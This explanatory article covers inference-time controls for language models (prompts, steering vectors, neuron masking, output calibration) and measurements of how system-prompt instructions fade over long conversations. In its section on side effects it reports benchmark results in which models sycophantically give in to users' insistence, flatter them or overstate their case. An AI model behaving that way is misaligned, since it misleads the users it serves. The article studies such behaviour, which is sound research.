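# Steering language models at inference time, and why it is hard to sustain over a conversation

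## Where can a language model's behaviour be changed without retraining it?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes mainly from training, in which developers adjust the model's weights, billions of stored numbers, until its continuations are close to what they want. To change a finished model's behaviour, for example to get less stereotyped answers or a steadier tone, developers or users can train it further, which takes data and computing power. Alternatively, they can intervene while the model runs, without changing the weights. Running a trained model is called inference, so this kind of intervention is called an inference-time control.

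Developers commonly change a model's behaviour without retraining it by rewriting the prompt, correcting the model's output probabilities, adding a vector to its internal activations, or damping chosen neurons. These methods take little compute, and developers can switch any of them off. But Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* that such controls act at too shallow a level, stay the same from turn to turn, and suit single answers better than conversations. Assessing this claim requires knowing how a model produces a reply and what passes from one reply to the next.

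### From prompt to reply

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model supplies the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\,P(b\mid a)\,P(c\mid a,b)$$

To generate a reply, the software runs the model on the prompt, picks one token according to the model's output probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 such steps.

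Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out as a long series of additions. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running list is the token's residual stream, and its state at a given layer is the token's activation there. If $x_i^{l}$ stands for the stream of token $i$ after layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

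$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from attention. The layer computes a key and a value for each token, and also a query for the current token. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the current token's stream. The second addition comes from the feed-forward network, which, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes, works only on the current position. Earlier tokens, including those of an instruction at the top of the prompt, can therefore affect the computation at the current token only through attention.

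Each neuron $u$ in the feed-forward network produces a single number $n_u$ for the current token, which multiplies a fixed vector $w_u$ stored in the weights. The network's output is the sum $\sum_u n_u w_u$, so the more active a neuron is, the more of its vector it adds to the residual stream.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

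Since the layers only add to the stream, the final logits are, apart from the rescaling, a sum of contributions from every attention head and neuron. A vector that a developer adds halfway up the stack becomes one more term in that sum. It also changes the input to all the layers above, and so changes what they add.

### What carries over to the next turn

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. The model retains nothing between turns. *SwiftCache* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation as a sequence of independent requests, each containing all the earlier text followed by the user's new message. The input at turn $t$ is $[u_1, y_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, u_t]$, where $u$ is a user message and $y$ is a reply.

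Commercial interfaces work the same way. In the companies' developer documentation, OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. Both companies also offer to store the history so that developers don't have to resend it. The earlier text is still part of the input, however, and OpenAI bills all of it again as input tokens when a developer chains one response to the next.

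Recomputing the whole history at every turn would be slow, so the serving software can store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. These stay the same as the conversation grows because they depend only on the token itself and the ones before it. On a set of real chat conversations with an average input of 6,231 tokens, Hu and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds to the first token of a reply with the cache and 0.72 seconds without it. In the same data, nine in ten user messages had fewer than 132 tokens, while one conversation in ten ran past 13,000 in total. Late in a long conversation, nearly all of the model's input is therefore earlier conversation, much of it the model's own output.

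*KV-LTM* (2026) distinguishes exact reuse of cached data from schemes that rearrange cached pieces and may give a different result from a fresh computation. In exact reuse, the cached tokens form the unmodified beginning of the new input, and the new tokens follow at the end. Changing one word at the top of the conversation therefore makes the cache for everything after it useless. For this reason, Anthropic lets developers add a system instruction partway through a conversation on its recent models. The instruction goes at the end of the history, so the cache before it stays valid.

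### Four places to intervene

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) grouped existing ways of changing a model's output by where they act: on the weights, the prompt, the token embeddings, the activations or the decoding step, where the software chooses tokens. Retraining changes the weights, while methods in the other four groups leave them unchanged.

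| Control | What it changes | Access it needs | Work added per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | A prompt box | Attention over the extra tokens |
| Steering vector | The residual stream at one or more layers | The weights, on a server the developer controls | One vector addition per chosen layer |
| Neuron masking | The output of chosen neurons | The weights, on a server the developer controls | One multiplication per chosen neuron |
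| Output calibration | The probabilities after the last layer | Token probabilities, and the sampling step if every token needs correcting | Arithmetic on one list of scores |

A prompt acts on the input, but its tokens also alter later activations through attention. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore treat prompting as a form of activation steering, and they find that it strongly shifts the activations of some tokens while barely changing others. *On representation steering* estimates that a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 5% to cache memory once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens. That is optimistic for the longest prompts, since the overhead is the prompt's share of the context, and 400 tokens fall to 5% only at 8,000. Turner and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, conceded that prompting uses fewer resources than theirs.

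Activation steering adds a steering vector $v$, a direction that corresponds to some behaviour, to the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer: $h \leftarrow h + c\,v$. The number $c$ is the steering strength. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, the stream holds 1,600 numbers per token, so steering takes 1,600 additions per token at that layer, which is negligible compared with the rest of the computation. Access to the model's activations is harder to get. Turner and colleagues noted in 2023 that commercial interfaces generally did not expose them, which leaves the method to people who have the model's weights. *EasySteer* (2025) makes steering easier for them to deploy by building it into vLLM, a program for serving models to many users.

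Neuron masking needs the same access. It multiplies chosen neurons by a gate $g_u$ between 0 and 1, so that the feed-forward output becomes $\sum_u g_u n_u w_u$. Nadeem and colleagues report that computing and applying the gates adds about 1.3 milliseconds per turn to a forward pass of 28.1 milliseconds, or under 5%. They also report 22 to 28 milliseconds per turn for scoring, and 703 milliseconds per dialogue, roughly 25 forward passes, for tracing which neurons contribute to biased output. They say that the scoring takes place offline, before deployment, so the 5% excludes the time needed to find the mask.

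Output calibration, the last step on the path, corrects the model's probabilities for an estimated bias. For example, if a model leans towards "yes" whatever the question, calibration lowers the probability of "yes" before the software picks a token. (In machine learning, "calibration" can also mean matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy.) In principle, an outsider can calibrate a choice among a few answers through any interface that returns token probabilities, but some interfaces don't return them. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models and describes it as the expected response for the GPT-5 series.

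Anyone can test prompts on the strongest commercial models, but outside researchers can test steering vectors and masks only on models with public weights. Most published results on activations and neurons therefore come from public models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and these results may not hold for larger models.

### What "lightweight" and "reversible" mean

Researchers call a control "lightweight" if it takes little preparation or if it adds little computation when the model runs (the last column of the table), and a control may do only one of these. Turner and colleagues compute a vector from as little as a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", using only forward passes, so any machine that can run the model can also produce the vector. The mask of Nadeem and colleagues takes little computation to apply, but they find the neurons using integrated gradients,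 which requires many backward passes through the network, as training does, though without changing any weights.

A control is reversible if removing it restores the model exactly, so that the same input text gives the same probabilities as before. All four controls are reversible because none of them changes the weights. Nadeem and colleagues contrast this with training, which they call irreversible after deployment, but a developer who kept a copy of the old weights can reload it. Reloading swaps the whole model for every user, whereas a developer can apply or drop an inference-time control for one conversation, one turn or even one token. Nadeem and colleagues also list neuron pruning among the reversible methods, then call pruning irreversible a few sentences later. Both can be true, depending on the implementation. Deleting a neuron's weights is permanent unless a copy exists, while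 a gate set to zero at run time can be reopened immediately.

Text that a model writes while steered stays in the conversation after the steering stops. Suppose a steering vector pushes a model towards the subject of weddings for three turns, and the developer removes it before the fourth. The model is back to normal, but its input now contains three replies about weddings, and it will condition on them as on any other text. Nothing in the text marks those replies as steered. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, and that developers can write them by hand.

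The key-value cache can also hold a trace of steering. While the vector is on, every layer from the point of addition upwards computes its keys and values from altered activations, and the cache stores them. If the developer turns the vector off but keeps the cache, later tokens still attend to the altered entries. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) describes caches that match stored data by the token sequence alone, and such a cache would reuse steered entries unless its engineers added a check. Clearing the cache and recomputing it from the text removes the trace but slows down one reply. The same applies to masking. Calibration doesn't change the activations, so it leaves a trace only in the text, and deleting an instruction from the top of the prompt forces a recomputation anyway.

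### The criticism in three parts

Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that inference-time controls are lightweight and reversible. Their objection, which they qualify with "typically" and "largely", combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

They first say that the controls act at shallow levels. In their account, calibration adjusts token probabilities but not the activation patterns behind them. (Their term "sequential calibration" has no standard definition, and they cite a 2019 review of work on gender bias for it. It most likely means calibration applied token by token during generation.) The criticism applies more easily to calibration than to a steering vector, which acts in the middle of the network. "Shallow" can mean several things, so a test of the claim must first specify which meaning it uses.

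The next claim is that the controls are static across turns, meaning that someone chooses the setting beforehand and it stays the same however the conversation develops. This is often true by construction, but the claim that it does harm needs evidence. Nadeem and colleagues argue that bias builds up gradually as earlier turns prime later ones. They also argue that a neuron which amplifies a stereotype in one context may carry ordinary facts in another, so a fixed mask suppresses too much when no bias is present. Their remedy is a mask whose strength changes with the conversation. However, a fixed setting can have varying effects. Heyman and Vandeputte describe prompts that act unevenly even though their wording never changes. Testing for harm means measuring whether a static control becomes less effective or damages the text as turns accumulate, and whether an adaptive one does better on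 the same conversations.

Lastly, Nadeem and colleagues hold that researchers have designed these controls for single answers. Checking this means finding out whether the published tests stop after one reply, and whether a control that passes such a test still works at the tenth turn, when the input contains nine earlier replies. Nadeem and colleagues report that prompting fails once accumulated context overrides the instruction, and that repeated steering makes replies less coherent and fluent. They compared methods on two models with 7 billion parameters and ran a smaller check on one with 24 billion.

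## How long does an instruction in the prompt hold?

Nadeem and colleagues object to prompting on the grounds that the growing conversation eventually overrides the instruction. Several other groups have measured how well models follow an instruction as a conversation goes on, and most found a decline. The speed of the decline varies widely with the model and the instruction, and researchers disagree about what causes it and whether it levels off.

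### How a prompt acts on later tokens

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the first user message. It may contain rules ("Always reply in French"), a role ("You are a patient maths tutor") or examples, which are sample questions with the kind of answer the developer wants. Training has made the model likely to produce text that fits a stated rule or role and continues the pattern in any examples. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through attention, so an instruction affects turn 20 only if the tokens of that turn still attend to it or to earlier text that it shaped.

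Each attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for the earlier tokens into shares. The shares add up to 1, so the instruction competes with everything else in the conversation. As an illustration, suppose that an instruction is 50 tokens long and that a head gives each of those tokens a score 2 higher than every other token. This advantage multiplies a token's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Beside $n$ other tokens, the instruction's share of attention is

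$$\pi = \frac{50\,e^{2}}{50\,e^{2}+n}$$

The instruction gets about 71% of the attention with 150 other tokens and about 7% with 5,000, although the instruction and the scores are the same. To keep 71% with 5,000 other tokens, its score advantage would have to rise from 2 to about 5.5. Real attention heads don't score all other tokens equally, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, which researchers call attention dilution.

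### Drift within eight rounds

An early measurement comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot separate system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each side per round. Then, at each round in the history, they replaced the incoming message with a test question and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. If the system prompt was "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The full set had 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember.

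In 200 such conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open-weight model, the scores fell gradually over the eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could have picked up only from the partner's messages.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. In the attention head they plot, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If simple dilution were the cause, the share would fall smoothly with every added token, whoever wrote it. To explain this, they prove that in a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks, the vectors of tokens the model generates stay close to the narrow range of directions that the prompt occupies, while a user's text can bring in new directions. They offer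 attention decay as a hypothesis about drift, since they had seen only that the two occur together.

They then tested a remedy called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks all other weights so the total is still 1. With $k=0.5$, the 7% in the illustration becomes 26% and the 71% becomes 84%, so the share grows by the largest factor where it has fallen most. Split-softmax needs no training, but it needs access to the model's attention weights.

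Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities. All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and lowered it more at higher strengths. At equal MMLU loss, split-softmax kept the model to its instruction at least as well as the alternatives. Guidance worked very well in the first round and then faded. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse late, though repetition used up a good deal of the context window. The comparison covered only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

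Newer models still become less likely to follow an instruction as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ten open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters in simulated conversations of 50 turns. They took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chat logs and had another model judge whether each reply obeyed them. The judge was right 94% of the time on test answers written to follow or break a rule. When the user gave one rule at the start, the share of replies that obeyed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For Gemini, the best of the group, it fell by at most 12%.

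Following several rules was harder than following one. Average accuracy dropped by 38% when all three rules were given at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. Some of the late decline may be due to the sliding window that Canaverde and colleagues used for conversations that outgrew a model's context length, since it can cut off the earliest text.

### Is dilution the cause?

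Xiang (2026) tested most directly how long a prompt's influence lasts, in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, using small models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the activations along that text. Because the text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. If attention were spread evenly over the tokens, the effect of reading the prompt directly would shrink with an $\alpha$ of 1. In trained models the decay was slower, with an $\alpha$ of about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, making the text ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter.

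The prompt's effect fades more slowly than it would from dilution by later text alone, because later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on. In untrained networks, this indirect path accounts for nearly all of the difference the prompt still makes late in the text, and the effect fades more slowly than in trained networks.

Xiang then cancelled the dilution in the 160-million-parameter model by adding $\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the attention scores of prompt tokens, where $P$ is the length of the prompt and $q$ is the current position. This gives the prompt the kind of growing advantage that the 50-token instruction would need. In the last layer measured, $\alpha$ fell from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang boosted an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, and $\alpha$ fell only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to be necessary for most of the forgetting in these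 small models. However, cancelling it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16%.

These results only partly support Li and colleagues. More attention to the prompt does preserve its influence, which is the idea behind split-softmax. But Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor measure of influence in trained models, because much of the attention goes to "sinks", such as the first token, which carry no information specific to the prompt. The prompt's influence may therefore change during a reply even if its share of attention stays constant. In a preliminary run, the prompt's influence also faded at about the same rate whether a human or the model had written the text that followed, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the model's own text barely weakens it.

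Xiang also tested the boost in eight-turn conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. The system prompt asked for French, but the user wrote in English. The model replied entirely in French in 78% of conversations without a boost and in 84% to 91% with one. Xiang calls these differences trends, since there were only 32 conversations per condition. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew with the conversation.

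Length alone can't explain the results of Canaverde and colleagues. In some of their conversations, the user replaced the rule with a new one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, with 40 replies already in the context. Under even dilution, a new rule at turn 41 would start out weak because its share would depend on the amount of other text, not on the rule's position. Recent text must therefore have some advantage. Accuracy also fell faster after each replacement than it had after turn 1, possibly because the history now contained replies written under other rules.

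The content of the history also affects how long an instruction holds. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) distinguishes dilution from "attention pollution", in which earlier errors or distracting content interfere with later replies. Earlier text can also reinforce an instruction. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could no longer identify the prompt's details, phrasing or genre from their text, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time after 512 tokens, against 50% by chance. The first words were in that language, and each later word followed from them. An instruction such as "Reply in French" probably benefits in the same way, because every French reply is another example for the model to continue, but a lapse into English becomes an example too. A rule that has little visible effect on the text,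 such as one about a topic that hasn't come up yet, doesn't get this support.

### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a bounded level. They measure it by comparing two models on the same conversation. If $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution over next tokens at turn $t$, and $p_t$ is that of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also has the original goal, then drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

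$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the tested model favours tokens that the reference model makes unlikely. They describe its course with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change in divergence, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The systematic change may depend on how far the model has already drifted. If $g_t$ is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, divergence settles around a level $D^*$ where the expected change is zero, and a reminder lowers that level.

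In one constrained-writing test, the model must rewrite a passage at every turn as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, while the user makes requests that conflict with these rules, such as "Add a personal anecdote". In an example about photosynthesis with a limit of 100 to 130 words, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote 118 words at the first turn, 170 at the second and 160 at the third. A reminder restated the rules at the fourth turn, and the model wrote 125 words. GPT-4.1 stayed within the limit throughout. The test does not isolate forgetting, because a model that becomes chattier is also following the user's latest request.

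Over the eight turns of this task, the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. The evidence that a force pulls it back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line, $D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t$, and read a negative slope $b$ as a restoring force, with the equilibrium at $-a/b$. However, a series that varies around a fixed average, independently from turn to turn, also gives a slope of about $-1$, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. Their slope for LLaMA-3.1-70B is $-1.05$. For the 8-billion-parameter model with reminders it is $-2.44$, which would reverse the sign of every deviation and make it 1.4 times as large on the next turn, so the fitted process doesn't settle.

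Longer tests suggest that the decline continues. Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling over 50 turns. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who writes a friend 14 messages about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell fastest at the start but was still falling at the end.

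Leins and colleagues don't think this directly contradicts the equilibrium account, because one measure compares a model with a reference model and the other compares it with its own earlier behaviour. They also suggest that in task-oriented conversations the other party keeps bringing up the goal, while the friend in their scenario never mentioned the student's condition. If they are right, drift levels off in conversations that contain reminders.

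### Do reminders help?

Reminders slow drift in most of the tests. Dongre and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and had the tested models play the customer. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. However, in their fits, the equilibrium level of divergence for the 70-billion-parameter model rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although they report that reminders lower it.

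The persona experiment was larger, with 1,200 conversations, and compared reminders that differed in content and timing. One kind repeated the full persona description. Another was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona. For a third, a separate model used the latest ratings to write a short instruction about whatever behaviour had slipped. Each reminder stayed in the model's context for its next reply only.

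| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slower decline than with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona | When drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences | When drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored instruction | When drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

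The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. None of the reminders stopped the decline. Waiting for signs of drift was no better overall than a fixed schedule, perhaps because the drift had to become noticeable before it triggered a reminder. The tailored instruction did far better than the rest, but the comparison favours it somewhat because the model that wrote it was given scores for each symptom on the same scale that Leins and colleagues used to measure success. They also didn't test tailored instructions on a fixed schedule, so it is hard to separate the effect of the content from that of the timing.

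A single reminder helped only briefly. With reminders on the fixed schedule, the symptom score hardly changed over a stretch that included one (−0.6 points for the two-sentence version and +0.8 for the full persona), but it fell by about 5 points over stretches without one. The stretches without a reminder include the steep early drop, which exaggerates the contrast. A developer who relies on reminders should therefore expect to keep sending them. Anthropic's option of adding a system instruction partway through a conversation makes this cheaper.

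How long a prompt holds also affects how other controls compare with it. Researchers often use a prompt as the baseline for steering over 10 to 30 turns. In a ten-turn test in *DIAL* (2026), the prompt ended with an overall score of 0.25, against 0.75 for steering. A prompt that appears once, at the top, is a weaker baseline than one the developer repeats.

### What else a prompt changes

An instruction can hold and still do harm by changing things it was not meant to change. A clear recent example involves sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by having a language model play a user who reacts to each reply, repeats requests and pushes back, whereas earlier multi-turn tests such as SYCON-Bench followed a fixed script. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies.

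They score sycophancy and "calibrated validation" separately. A model fails on sycophancy if it gives in to the user without good reason, flatters them or overstates their case. It fails on calibrated validation if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared about their feelings and circumstances, or overrides their choices. Suppose a user insists that the earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them for believing it. The model should disagree about the earth's shape and acknowledge the humiliation.

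The benchmark has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for validation. Under an ordinary system prompt, the eight models tested failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. These rates are high partly by design. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of every scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. They also count a conversation as failed if its worst reply is at fault, even if the fault is minor. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

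A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced failures on this measure. Gemini's failure rate dropped from 64.4% to 7.4%, and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. Models had most often broken the rule against giving in to mere insistence, and their average violation rate for that rule fell from 33% of scenarios to 5%. The instruction remained effective through five rounds of active pressure on some of the strongest models available in autumn 2026, but this doesn't show that it would still be effective at the fiftieth turn.

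The same prompt made the models colder. Validation failures rose for all eight, and the increase was statistically significant for five. Gemini's rate went from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6-Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. About half of these failures were severe, whereas nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. The prompt's wording explained only part of the effect. On a subset of 200 scenarios, a prompt that asked for accuracy but explicitly allowed warmth still increased coldness in two of four models.

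Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that required both firmness and acknowledgement. On the four models they tried, it cut sycophancy by about half or more (to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra), and at most 2 of the 110 validation scenarios failed. They had tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it shows what a prompt can achieve when its author knows exactly which side effects to guard against, which most developers don't know in advance.

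Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects more generally, in single requests to rewrite a text. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treat the original, the user's goal and the model's rewrite as points in the resulting four-dimensional space. The error is the gap between the rewrite and the goal. The part of it along the line from the original to the goal is miscalibration, which means the model made the requested change too strongly or too weakly. The part at right angles to that line is a side effect. They divide the side effect by the distance from the original to the rewrite, which gives a figure from 0 (no side effects) to 1 (only side effects).

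Suppose a user asks a model to raise a text's difficulty by 0.4 and change nothing else. If the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.3, it falls short of the request by a quarter, and its side-effect score is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.71$. The median for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model on this measure, was 0.718, so a typical rewrite changed other attributes about as much as the requested one. A common side effect was that the model made texts more formal when the user asked for harder ones.

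On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the line from the prompt that told the model to change nothing else and adding specific instructions reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high under every wording tried. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower median error than any model tested, including GPT-4.1, had with a single attempt. So the model can produce the right text but seldom does so on the first try. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

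Chang and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task, with only difficulty and formality. Mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that the untrained model reached with the best of 128 attempts. The side-effect score did not improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's score was low partly because it had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects.

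## What does correcting the output probabilities achieve?

The wording of a prompt can unintentionally bias a model. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, their order alone can make one answer more likely, whatever the question. Output calibration is meant to remove this bias. Researchers developed it for tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as labelling a film review positive or negative. Calibrating free text is much harder because a developer has to correct every token.

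### Dividing out the bias

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied how the examples in a prompt affect GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering the same four film reviews in the prompt could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. The model favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt or came near the end. After three positive examples and one negative, in that order, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. It also favoured common words, choosing "book" 11 times as often as "artist" in a task with 14 equally frequent categories.

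These biases mostly shifted the probabilities for all questions in the same direction. With one prompt, the model rated too many reviews as positive. Its probabilities already separated positive reviews from negative ones, so raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 made it 94% accurate.

Contextual calibration looks for the right cut-off without any labelled data. Zhao and colleagues replace the question with a content-free input such as "N/A", for which an unbiased model should rate all answers as equally likely. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of answer $k$ for question $x$, and $b_k$ is its probability for the content-free input, the calibrated answer is

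$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{p_k(x)}{b_k}$$

Suppose that a content-free input gives probabilities of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and that a real question gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the real question's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.86 and 1.33, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". With two possible answers, the correction amounts to raising the cut-off for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7.

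Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four examples in the prompt, the largest version (175 billion parameters) improved from 61.0% to 85.9% at sorting news articles by topic. Calibration had little room to help where the model already did well. On film reviews with eight examples, its accuracy fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%.

### What counts as a neutral input?

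A content-free input can carry its own bias, and it can miss bias that comes from the subject of the task. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J random words from a set of tweets used to test hate-speech detection. The model assigned the label "hate" a probability of 0.95. Random English words produced no such preference.

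Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore estimates the bias from random words taken from the task's own texts. It makes 20 strings $r_j$ of these words, each as long as an average text, and averages the model's probabilities over them:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p_k(r_j)$$

It then divides by $b_k$ as before. On three tweet-classification tasks without examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 56.0 without calibration, 65.9 with this method and 30.9 with contextual calibration.

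Random words can also mislead when a task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Correcting for this false bias cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

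Batch calibration uses real questions instead. If $s_k(x)$ is the log-probability of answer $k$, the method subtracts its average over a batch of $M$ unlabelled questions:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \left[ s_k(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_k(x_i) \right]$$

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so the correction has the same form as the others. About ten questions are enough for a good estimate. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 classification tasks with two sizes of PaLM 2:

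| Calibration | Source of the bias estimate | Extra model runs | Accuracy, PaLM 2-S | Accuracy, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | "N/A" | 1 | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | Random words from the task | 20 | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | Other questions from the task | 0 | 74.4% | 81.1% |

The scores show that calibration depends heavily on the quality of the bias estimate, and that a poor estimate can give worse results than no calibration. But these models are several generations old, so developers can't use the scores to predict how much calibration would help today.

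Batch calibration treats any answer that is common across the batch as a sign of bias, which is reasonable only if the true answers are roughly balanced. If "yes" is correct for nine questions in ten, the method subtracts some of the evidence for the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues raised average accuracy by one point by multiplying the correction by a number fitted to labelled questions.

All three methods also apply the same correction to every question, whereas the effect of a prompt's wording can differ between questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and attributed 54% of the variation in results on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped with one example could hurt with another. Calibration can remove only the shift that all questions share. Such a shift could still account for part of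 the 54%, since it changes the answers only to questions near the cut-off.

### When the conversation moves the bias

The model's earlier answers in a conversation act much like examples in a prompt. If it has just answered "no" several times, the preference for recent answers that Zhao and colleagues found could make another "no" more likely. Suppose that by turn 8 the history has moved the bias from 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" to 0.4 and 0.6, and that the model gives a new question 0.45 for "yes" and 0.55 for "no". A developer who still divides by the old bias gets 0.26 and 0.74, so the answer is "no". Dividing by the new bias gives 0.55 and 0.45, which changes the answer to "yes".

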